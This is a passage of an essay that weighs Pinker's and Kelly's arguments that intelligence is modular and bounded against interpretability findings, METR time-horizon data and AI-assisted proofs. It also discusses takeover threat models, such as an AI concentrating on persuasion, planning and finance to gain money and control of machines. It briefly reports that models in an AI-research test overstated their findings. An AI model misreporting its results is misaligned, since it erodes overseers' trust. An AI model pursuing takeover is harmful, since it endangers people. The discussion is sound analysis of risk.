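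The view suggested that AI would progress one gadget at a time. This seemed right in the 2010s, when separate programs recognized faces, played Go and translated text. In his chapter for *Possible Minds*, Pinker attributed many of these successes to faster chips and more data instead of a better understanding of intelligence. He meant this as a reason for doubt, but much of the range of later language models came from faster chips and more data.

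### Three senses of "one system"

A language model could count as one system because one procedure trains it, because it has one set of weights (the parameters that training adjusts), or because it uses the same internal mechanism for every subject.

Language models are largely unified in the first sense. At each step, the training program compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It measures error the same way for recipes, proofs and court judgments, which answers Cosmides and Tooby's worry about standards of success, at least for written material. The later stages of training are less uniform, because companies collect special data and build special graders for fields such as programming, but these stages still adjust the same network by much the same method.

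The second sense is easy to establish but shows little. A single file can hold a model's weights, but it could also hold four hundred networks that share only a program for routing questions to them. Some commercial chatbots send different questions to different models, so a product with one name may have several sets of weights.

Only the third sense bears directly on whether intelligence is a collection of specialized mechanisms. To test it, researchers have to find out which parts of a model are active in which tasks, and what happens when they change those parts.

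### How Claude adds and translates

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to trace the mechanisms inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Because a single artificial neuron often seems to do several unrelated things, they built a stand-in for parts of the network out of 30 million "features", each of which is active only occasionally and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they mapped which features influenced which others, then altered the corresponding activity in the real model to check whether its output changed as the map implied. For example, when Claude was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they replaced its "Texas" features with "California" ones, and it answered Sacramento instead of Austin.

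In one study, researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the computation used the same features in all three languages, rather than a separate store of opposites for each. Some of these features represented "small" and others the idea of an opposite. When the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, Claude produced a suitable synonym in each language. They could also change "small" to "hot", or change the language of the answer, without affecting the rest of the computation.

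The sharing was incomplete. Of 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were among the influential ones in all three. The synonym features also worked only when amplified to several times their normal strength. Lindsey and colleagues compared paragraphs with their translations and found that the first and last stages of processing were highly language-specific, while the middle stages shared more features across languages. Claude shared more than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts.

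Claude uses separate mechanisms even to add two numbers. For 36 plus 59, one pathway estimates that the total is near 92 and another works out that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. Its account of its own workings is therefore poor evidence about whether it has modules.

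The feature for adding a 6 to a 9 is also active in text that has little to do with sums. One example was a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and Claude had to predict the minute it ended. Another was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude had to predict the year. If the year before the journal's first volume was 1959, volume 36 came out 36 years later, in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6-and-9 feature with one for adding two 9s, Claude changed the year to 1998.

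Claude has specialised parts, but many of them specialise in an operation that is useful in many domains. One part, for example, adds final digits for both astronomers and librarians. Pinker's examples of gadgets each serve a particular domain, such as finding food, making friends or bringing up children.

Other parts of the model look like domain knowledge. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude reached "basketball" partly through features specific to Jordan and partly through a general route activated by the word "sport". Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel routes for nearly every prompt they examined. They warn that their method may make one mechanism look like two when it splits a concept into several features. A model may therefore share more mechanisms across domains than they could detect.

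### A workspace that many tasks share

Newer research has looked for sharing on a larger scale. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) is named after a neuroscience theory that many specialised brain processes work separately and unconsciously, and a small shared channel makes some of their results available to all the others. The researchers looked for something similar in Claude. For every word in its vocabulary, they found the pattern of internal activity that, on average across a thousand varied prompts, makes the model more likely to use that word later. They called these patterns the J-space.

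Claude has internal patterns for ideas that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude activates the pattern for "spider" and then answers 8. If researchers replace that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answers 6.

They also replaced Claude's internal pattern for "France" with the one for "China" while it answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. Its answers changed to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one edit should have changed at most one answer. Instead, its knowledge of capitals and its knowledge of currencies both take their input from the same place. In parts of the network, these patterns have about a hundred times as many components reading from or writing to them as ordinary patterns do.

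The J-space can hold a few dozen concepts at once and makes up under a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers deleted its contents, Claude still wrote fluently, recognised whether a text was positive or negative, and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But it almost never succeeded at reasoning in several steps, and it became worse at summaries and rhyming verse than a much smaller model.

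Neurologists use this kind of evidence to identify separate mechanisms in people. If an injury takes away one ability and spares another, the two probably depend on different mechanisms. By the same logic, fluent writing and multi-step reasoning depend on partly different mechanisms in Claude. The division depends on whether a task is routine, and tasks on the same subject can fall on either side. In another test, Claude read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said that the language was French, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in it. When given the routine task of continuing the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

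The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, notes that this kind of network has "no obviously separable input processors", and it does not claim that the other nine-tenths of the activity comes from sealed-off specialists like Fodor's. The method covers only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the network.

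### Can anyone take one subject out?

If a model used a separate mechanism for each subject, researchers should be able to find and remove it. They have had some success with language as a whole. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed a test that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas, which compares responses to sentences with responses to lists of meaningless words. In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), they report that switching off the small share of a model's units that respond most selectively to sentences badly damages its performance on language tasks, while switching off the same number of random units does little. They found comparable units for reasoning and for understanding other people in some models but not in others.

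This is good evidence that the units of a language model are not interchangeable, but weaker evidence that the model contains gadgets in Pinker's sense, because it does everything through language.

Single subjects have been harder to remove. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of deleting it. Accompanying work also found that models store facts in a distributed way. Better methods may be able to remove a subject cleanly, but at present a model's knowledge of hacking does not behave like a separate, removable part.

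Some networks have explicit divisions. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each word to a few of them. This saves computation because most of the network is idle at any moment. Nobody assigns the experts subjects such as law or biology, despite the name. The router and the experts learn together.

In 2024, Mistral AI examined its Mixtral model, which sends each word to two of eight experts, and found no obvious division by topic. Biology abstracts and philosophy papers went to much the same experts. The choice of experts depended more on the form of the text, such as the indentation in a computer program. Later that year, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues got a different result with OLMoE, which uses eight of 64 experts per layer. Some of its experts were much more active on scientific papers or computer code than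 on ordinary web pages. They suggested that Mixtral's experts might all have started as copies of one network, which would limit how far they could diverge. Training can therefore produce division by subject, but doesn't have to. Even in OLMoE, the categories were broad kinds of document, far from a separate mechanism for each human pursuit.

### How incomplete the picture is

Nobody can yet list all the mechanisms in a large language model, so we can't count them. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their maps on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were among the successes. Even in those cases, the maps captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their stand-in for the model also leaves out the mechanism that moves information between words, which was important in the test of opposites.

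In December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to fully understand networks by breaking them down into components. The team now prioritizes work that could improve safety within about 18 months, and also studies models at other levels of description. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey also mentions that a recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. More of the reasoning now happens inside the network, where it is hardest to observe, and findings from 2024 about a small model may not apply to newer ones.

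In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that neurons only appeared to do several unrelated jobs. The best-known example is a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. As a working hypothesis, Cammarata proposes that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If this is right, it will become much easier to test for modules, meaning groups of neurons that work independently. But understanding what each neuron does wouldn't by itself show that such groups exist.

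### Tools, teams and the society of minds

People now usually use language models through products that can search the web, run programs and call other models. Krakauer thinks that testing a model without its tools is like testing literate people but forbidding them to write. On this view, intelligence belongs to the person or model together with the tools, and since the tools now include other language models, AI is "becoming a society of minds".

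The phrase echoes Marvin Minsky, who proposed in 1986 that a mind consists of many small agents, each too simple to have a mind of its own. That description fits part of a modern AI product well. A calculator or a chess engine is a gadget that somebody programmed for one domain, so a chatbot that calls one is partly a contraption.

Teams of AI agents are a poor fit for Minsky's "society of mind". He wanted to explain how intelligence arises from parts that have none, whereas each member of such a team is about as general as the whole. Often the members are copies of one model with different instructions, such as one to write a program and another to look for mistakes. Each copy could do the other's job, and either could translate a letter. The team divides its labour as an office does between an accountant and a lawyer, and this division isn't evidence for or against modules within any one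 model.

### Do learned modules vindicate Pinker?

Pinker's definition arguably allows for what researchers have found. He wrote that the modules "acquire, or are programmed with" their knowledge, so a module doesn't have to be innate or written by a programmer. If a module is anything with a special job, Claude's separate pathways for finding the size of a sum and its last digit would qualify.

However, almost any capable system would count as modular under such a broad definition, because a network whose parts all did the same thing could not do much. The claim is substantial only if it also means that the parts match domains, or that each domain needs separate development. The evidence so far is mostly against parts matching domains, since Claude reuses so much across languages and subjects, though features tied to particular people and OLMoE's experts for code support the idea.

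A single procedure trains a whole language model, but that doesn't show that the model contains a single mechanism. Defenders of modules can point out that natural selection is also a single procedure, and it produced separate organs such as eyes and livers and, if Pinker is right, mental organs.

The reply works as a description of how the finished system is structured, but it doesn't save the forecast that AI would advance gadget by gadget, which was about what engineers would have to do. If one training run can produce the gadgets for Turkish, contract law and organic chemistry together, engineers don't need to design each one, even if the gadgets are separate inside the model. Training may also build new abilities from old ones. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude's general concept of a harmful request, which seems to have formed in the later stages of training, draws on features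 for particular kinds of harm that it had learned earlier.

Pinker also wrote that a real intelligence has to learn about the world "one domain at a time". A language model's training mixes all the domains together, so it seems to be a counterexample, but the text it learns from exists because chemists spent centuries on chemistry and lawyers on law. The model gets the results of that work without repeating it. People have left no such record of some skills, including much of what a babysitter or a plumber knows by touch, and somebody may still have to collect that experience separately for each job.

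## Does intelligence have a limit, and is it near the human level?

Intelligence almost certainly has limits, but they do not seem to be near the human level, and machines are already well past that level at some tasks. Kelly and Pinker were right that no mind can work out everything just by thinking. But to be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, an AI would only have to do much better than people in nearly every field, so the limits would only have to be far enough above the human level to allow that.

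### Four statements about limits

Kelly and Pinker's remarks on this subject combine four statements, and forecasts of superintelligence depend on only some of them.

| Statement | Kelly and Pinker | What it means for a forecast of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is infinite | Both deny it | The forecast does not need it |
| Intelligence has a limit | Both assert it | The forecast is compatible with it |
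| The limit is near the human level | Kelly suggests it, Pinker does not | The forecast fails if this is true |
| Thinking alone solves most problems | Both deny it | The forecast needs it only if it promises sudden cures or inventions |

Kelly asks of human intelligence, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" In The Technium, he argues that science knows of no infinite physical quantity, listing temperature, space, time and speed, and infers that reason is probably finite too. Cosmologists don't know whether space is finite. Speed does have a limit, but it is far above the human level, since light travels about 25 million times as fast as the quickest sprinter.

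In his chapter for *Possible Minds*, Pinker complained that people confuse a future AGI with the all-knowing Laplace's demon. He argued that no computer will ever be omniscient, and that "understanding does not obey Moore's Law", the rule of thumb that computer chips double in complexity about every two years.

Weather forecasting shows how a limit on knowledge can still be well above the human level. Suppose the errors in a forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather a million times more accurately would then extend the forecast by only about 40 days, because a million is roughly twenty doublings. Real errors grow faster at small scales, so the true gain would be smaller. No mind could forecast next year's weather this way, but one that could forecast even two weeks further than our best forecasters would be far ahead of them.

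### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Pinker's fullest discussion of the subject is his 2022 exchange with Aaronson, who replied to an essay by Pinker with his example of an AI that thinks like Einstein, but a thousand times faster. Aaronson assumed that thinking is a form of computation, so a program could in principle simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Given the physics of 1904, the program would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. It could propose experiments, but would have to wait a very long time, by its own clock, for human physicists to carry them out. Aaronson then added equally fast versions of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, of Jane Austen and of Pinker himself, and asked whether this group would not soon be the main intellectual force on Earth.

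Besides doubting that Einstein's brilliance was general, Pinker made two arguments about limits. One was that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a thousandfold increase in speed would be "a rounding error" in the time needed to find the right one. The arithmetic is correct for a blind search. If a program tries every theory in order of length, each extra bit doubles the number of candidates, so a program a thousand times faster gets only about ten bits further in the same time. Pinker concluded that progress depends on searching the right tiny part of the space of theories, which takes quality as well as speed.

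Aaronson called this a "switcheroo". The simulated Einstein already had Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts before Aaronson sped it up. He chose this roundabout example, instead of just imagining someone better than Einstein, to avoid assuming anything that might be impossible. Aaronson seems right. Einstein took about ten years to get from special to general relativity, and the same steps at a thousand times the speed would take under four days, no matter how many theories he skipped.

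Pinker's other argument was that the speed of science is limited by how fast scientists can collect data. Particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials take time to produce data however fast scientists think, and scientists also need the data to decide which theories are worth exploring. "Speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold," he wrote. This is hard to dispute. If half of a research project's time is spent waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thought can only double its pace, and if a tenth is, the limit is a tenfold speedup.

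The computer scientist Ernest Davis, commenting on the post, doubted that speed would help much even with the thinking. He imagined a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution. If this man worked a thousand times faster, he would presumably write thousands of mediocre papers. Davis also thought we couldn't be confident that a faster Einstein would have produced much after general relativity. Einstein's career gives this some support, since he spent about thirty years looking for a unified theory of physics and did not find one.

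Aaronson answered that the example didn't depend on a lone genius, because the AI could be a community of great thinkers. He asked Davis whether such a community was impossible, was possible but would never exist, or would exist but not count as superintelligence. In the last case, he said, they disagreed only about a word. Davis replied that the word mattered. He saw little reason to think that what made Austen exceptional had anything in common with what made Ramanujan exceptional, and he argued that a great novel comes from a lifetime's experience rather than pure thought.

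By the end, Aaronson thought the real disagreement was about how much pure intellectual ability can change the world. That is a better question than whether the fast Einstein counts as a "superintelligence", because evidence can help answer it.

### Superman and the square circle

A month later Pinker compared superintelligence to superpowers. He argued that being able to define superpowers as flight, X-ray vision, great strength and so on, and to recognise Superman, doesn't mean that a single advanced physiology provides all these powers. Nor does it mean that engineers could produce such a physiology by scaling up steroids. Some machines fly and others detect X-rays, but they use different technologies.

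In reply, Aaronson distinguished between a coherent idea and a physically realisable one. He used "coherent" to mean roughly that we could recognise the thing if we saw it. A perpetual motion machine is coherent but violates the laws of physics, while a square circle is not coherent. Pinker had listed superintelligence alongside both. Aaronson pointed out that if we could recognise superintelligence, as Pinker now said, the only question left was whether it could exist.

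Pinker didn't accept the distinction. He said that he could claim to recognise a square circle too, by its four equal sides and its constant distance from the center. He used "incoherent" to mean that superintelligence corresponds to no single phenomenon in the world and is a projection of our imagination. Aaronson answered that nuclear bombs and digital computers had also corresponded to nothing in the world when people first imagined them.

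The Superman analogy is a good argument against expecting a single mechanism behind intelligence. But a robot that could fly, lift cars and had X-ray vision would have Superman's powers even if it used three unrelated technologies. Bostrom's definition likewise concerns what a mind can do, whether it uses many mechanisms or just one.

Aaronson also gave the most direct answer to Kelly's question about why human intelligence can't be the maximum. The width of the birth canal, the need to move and a small supply of energy limited the size of the human brain. Natural selection also didn't optimise it for algebraic number theory, which didn't help our ancestors survive. It would be a strange coincidence if a brain that developed under these constraints were close to the best that physics allows. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while a 200-megawatt data center uses as much power as ten million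 brains. More power doesn't guarantee more intelligence, but engineers have options that weren't available to evolution.

### Does any measure of AI's output grow exponentially?

Kelly had another reason to doubt that AI would far surpass human intelligence. He wrote in 2017 that AI performance was not doubling every three years, "or even every 10 years". The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a well-known believer in exponential progress, told him that AI advances one level at a time, with each level taking exponentially more effort. Kelly thought this was almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion.

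There is now a measure of output that has grown exponentially. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how difficult a task a model can complete, using the time that skilled people need for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that can be written as

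p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is called the 50% time horizon. It measures task difficulty rather than how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

According to METR (2026), the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth each year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

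Kelly's statement that no output grows exponentially is therefore false for at least one measure, although nobody had published it when he wrote. It is less clear how much we can infer about intelligence from the trend. METR's tasks are self-contained, and most have answers that a computer can check. The people who attempt them are new to the problem, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new employee two hours, and somebody familiar with the project might need much less time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR also tried tasks that require judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, though newer models were close to an acceptable standard. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

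Ordinary work seems to be harder for AI models than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside the companies. The comparison used time horizons, meaning the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

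The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons, however, could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same multiple of time can also mean different increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

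Whether progress looks exponential also depends on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises in a fairly straight line while time horizons curve sharply upwards, and argues that the two graphs show essentially the same progress on different scales. If the time horizon were proportional to capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in AI before it, which is hard to believe. Kurzweil's description fits the same data if each doubling of the horizon counts as one level, because AI is then climbing levels at a fairly steady rate.

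Nobody has a scale of intelligence with equal units, so there may be no fact about whether intelligence as a whole grows exponentially. This supports Kelly's view that intelligence has no single metric, but it also means he can't use slow growth as an argument. Nor can we use the trend to locate a ceiling. METR notes that a curve that eventually levels off looks exponential at first, so small differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of where it will level off. So far, METR has seen no sign of slowing.

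### What mathematics shows about the human ceiling

Mathematics is a good place to look for a human ceiling, because many of the cleverest people in history have worked on the same problems. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. If it is true, a standard formula for the number of primes up to x is off by at most √x ln x / (8π) whenever x is at least 2,657. When x is a trillion, the error is at most about 1.1 million in a count of 37.6 billion.

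On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines in the proof language Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). A 76,000-line version followed within the week, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed that version as well (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

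People had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years before Claude and Levent Alpöge proved it, so what unaided humans had achieved was not the limit of what was possible. This doesn't show that people could never have proved it without AI. The proof was joint work. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

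Aaronson had used this problem as an example in 2022. He told Davis that once AIs could prove the Riemann hypothesis, design new fusion reactors and write literary masterpieces by the thousand, the future would belong more to them than to us. He suggested returning to the question in a decade, and the proof came in less than half that time. But the proof depends less on the outside world than anything else on his list, because it needs no new data, whereas somebody has to build a fusion reactor to find out whether the design works.

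OpenAI found an exact limit on how few operations a Fourier transform needs. A Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. For a recording of n samples, the obvious method takes about n² operations, while the fast Fourier transform, which came into wide use after 1965, takes about n log n. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) operations are enough and that no method can use fewer, as Andreas Maier explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026). The result holds in the standard linear-circuit model, in which a method can only add values and multiply them by fixed numbers. A computer has checked the proof in Lean.

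With about a million samples (2<sup>20</sup>), and ignoring constant factors, the obvious method takes 1.1 trillion steps, the fast Fourier transform takes 21 million, and the best possible method takes 4.7 million. People have already made the calculation about 50,000 times faster, and within that model no intelligence could make it even five times faster again. This is the sort of case Kelly's question suggests, where the best human method is close to the limit.

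In chess, the best human players are much further from the limit. Lewis points out that the best engines make so few serious errors that they would draw endlessly from the normal starting position, so organisers start their games from unbalanced ones. This suggests that engines are approaching perfect play, while the human world champion is far below it. How close people are to the limit therefore varies by problem, and we cannot infer the ceiling for medicine or engineering from the low ceiling for Fourier transforms.

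### Where thinking has to wait for experiments

Kelly's argument against "thinkism" is stronger than his suggestion of a human ceiling. He argued that no AI could read about every past nuclear experiment and produce working fusion in a day, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would "know nothing new" without a particle collider. He thought simulations would not remove the need for experiments, because they run faster than reality only by leaving something out, and testing whether the omission matters takes real time. He accepted that AI would still speed up discovery significantly.

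The remark about the collider goes too far, because old data often contain discoveries that nobody has made yet. A commenter on Aaronson's post argued that the theories behind special relativity were in place by 1862, 43 years before Einstein's paper. If so, physicists in those years needed more thought, not more data. A simulation can also leave out details without harm. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without following every atom as it folds, though it could learn to do this only because biologists had spent decades measuring protein structures.

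A case from biology shows how thought and experiment combine. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to find cheaper ways of making proteins outside living cells. The model proposed mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 reactions, the cost of the protein they made was 40% below the previous best.

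GPT-5 had learned from a vast scientific literature and still needed thousands of measurements, as Kelly would expect. But the robots could run many reactions at once, so the project's length depended more on the number of rounds than on the number of reactions. A better thinker can choose more informative experiments and so need fewer rounds. If each round takes a week, cutting twenty rounds to six saves fourteen weeks. But greater intelligence can't shorten a round that involves watching cells age for three years.

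Kelly also wrote that inventing new kinds of minds takes data and trial and error as well as cleverness, so an AI could not simply think its way to a better AI. Epoch AI tested a similar idea in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Two models tried to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

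The result supports Kelly in one respect, because knowing the literature on AI was not enough to improve on it. It is weaker evidence that the need for experiments holds AI back. The models could run experiments and still did badly, and their reports overstated their findings. These failures look like poor judgement, which a more intelligent system might not have.

AI already seems to be speeding up AI research in another way, by doing much of the work for human researchers. Newsroom America mentions a METR study that found AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. The evidence is hard to assess from outside, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors.

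Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers what this implies for an intelligence explosion, in which better AI does more research and so produces still better AI. The process could stall if researchers run out of computing power for experiments, however much thinking their AIs do. Davidson argues that a doubling of the pace without such a shortage rules out the strongest versions of this objection, but that the shortage could still come later. The dispute about thinkism is therefore now partly a quantitative one about how far extra thought can make up for a fixed supply of experiments.

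### How far a limited mind could exceed people

Even if Kelly were right that no ability can go beyond the human maximum, one mind could still be far ahead of any person. Human ability varies widely. Von Neumann's brain had the same basic design as an average adult's, so the average adult is not at the limit. The best living geometer, surgeon and novelist are different people, partly because each had only one lifetime to practise. A machine that matched the best person in every field would stay within Kelly's limit, yet it would be better than any individual at almost everything.

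A machine that only matched the best specialist in each field would not quite be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. But it could work faster than those specialists, and its owners could make thousands of copies. Kelly could object that trade-offs prevent one mind from having all these abilities. That argument is separate from the one about ceilings on intelligence, and it is weaker for a machine that can have different parts for different jobs.

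Kelly and Pinker's claim survives in a weaker form. Every ability probably has a limit, some of those limits are close to what people can already do, and much of science has to wait for observations. In November 1915, Einstein used general relativity to calculate correctly how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight. Astronomers could confirm his figure only during a total eclipse, so they had to wait until May 1919. They would have had to wait until the same eclipse even if he had worked out the theory a thousand times faster in the autumn of 1915.

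## If these claims are right, is advanced AI less dangerous?

Even if all six claims were true, advanced AI could still be dangerous, because a machine doesn't need to be good at everything to do great harm. Kelly and Pinker offered the claims as reasons not to fear an AI takeover, though Kelly was less sure of that conclusion than his title suggests. At the end of his essay in The Technium, he called superhuman AI a remote existential threat worth considering. Like the people who worried about it, he thought engineers should build friendly AIs with values like ours. He compared it to an asteroid strike, which somebody should prepare for but which shouldn't govern climate policy or city planning.

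### Russell's chimpanzees

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, taken from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell accepts Kelly's premise that intelligence is multidimensional. One person may have more spatial intelligence than another but less social intelligence, so we can't rank all humans in a single order. Machines differ even more, and Russell thinks comparing AlphaGo's intelligence with that of Google's search engine is meaningless. But he rejects Kelly's conclusion that "smarter than humans" is meaningless and that all worries about superintelligence disappear.

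Russell's quick answer is that a machine could dominate people, exceeding them on every relevant dimension. He calls this a rather strong assumption and argues that AI could be dangerous without it. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits, and short-term memory is an important part of intelligence. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, and "smarter than a chimpanzee" is meaningless. Russell calls this "cold comfort to the chimpanzees", which survive only because people allow it, and to the species people have already wiped out. The same reasoning would be no more comfort to humans facing a machine.

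In *Book Review*, his 2020 review of Russell's book, the blogger Scott Alexander calls this technique "proving too much", or showing that an argument would also establish something absurd. Kelly could accept the supposed absurdity and say that humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees, only different. But he would still have to explain why humans keep chimpanzees in zoos and not the reverse, because the difference gave humans control over chimpanzees, whatever we call it.

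The claim about memory is disputable, because people who practised one chimpanzee's famous number task did about as well as the chimpanzee. Kelly's squirrel example would support Russell's argument equally well, because remembering thousands of acorns doesn't protect squirrels from people either.

More seriously, the example doesn't identify which abilities gave humans control. An unarmed person would probably lose a fight with a chimpanzee, and a person who grew up alone would never invent a rifle. People have power over other animals largely because they can talk, cooperate and build on what earlier generations learned. Russell has shown that a species can gain control without being better at everything, but not which advantages would give an AI control over people.

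### The abilities that influence the world

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a 2017 essay replying to Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, grants that no agent can solve every problem and that no design can be best on every dimension. For judging risk, however, it counts only the skills an agent needs to predict and influence the actual world, and it compares the AI with humanity as a whole instead of with one person. An AI could have those skills even if it were very bad at other things, such as comforting a child.

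Hoel argued that improving one mental ability usually worsens another. The essay replies that the human brain already sacrifices some ability to meet demands that an AI could avoid. The brain has to run on the energy a body can supply, survive infections and help a person get along with a group. An AI could drop these requirements and concentrate on the abilities that matter for influence.

Suppose every mind has 100 points to divide among 20 abilities. A human puts 5 points into each. An AI puts 20 points into each of five abilities, say programming, persuasion, planning, finance and engineering, and none into the rest. The human is better at fifteen of the abilities, but the AI is four times as strong in the other five, which could help it acquire money and control machines. Kelly used trade-offs to argue that no AI could be good at everything. In this example, the same trade-offs make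 the AI more dangerous, because it gives up only abilities it doesn't need.

The essay admits that we don't know very well which skills give an agent power in today's world. People may turn out to have a decisive advantage, such as hands or the trust of other people, but an AI may also gain influence through a skill that nobody thought to test.

### What the other claims would change

If there is no universal learner, that has almost no bearing on how dangerous advanced AI is. An AI that can't learn to sort random pictures may still be able to break into a bank's computers.

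Limits to intelligence would matter more, mainly because they would slow events down. Russell lists the argument that nothing in the universe is infinite among those that "hardly merit refutation", since a finite machine can still be far more capable than people. But if an AI has to wait for experiments and factories, people have more time to notice a problem. Popular Science quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam's example of an AI that designs a better chip for itself in an instant. Somebody still has to manufacture the chip, which takes energy, imported materials and highly specialised plants. Such delays are a good reason to doubt that an AI could take over in an afternoon, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could do so over ten years. The 2017 essay points out that even steady, non-exponential improvement could eventually exceed people's ability to follow it.

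The claim that intelligence consists of separate mechanisms gives no reason to think advanced AI is less dangerous. Pinker thinks human intelligence is a contraption of gadgets, and he also writes that humans used it to domesticate or exterminate other animals. So an AI wouldn't be safe just because it too was made of separate mechanisms.

If specialists always beat generalists, defenders might be able to counter each dangerous thing a general AI could do with a specialised system. A bank, for example, could rely on a fraud detector that no general model could fool. But attackers could build specialists too, and they may need to find only one weakness, while the defender has to protect everything.

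Machines can also kill without general intelligence. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), Russell warned that one truckload of small drones that find and attack people by themselves could kill a million people, because nobody would have to operate each drone. Pinker answered that we should compare smart weapons with the ordinary bombs and artillery that have killed millions. They disagreed about whether the drones would make war worse, but the danger Russell described would exist even if Kelly's forecast had come true and every AI had remained a narrow tool.

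### Drexler's world of services

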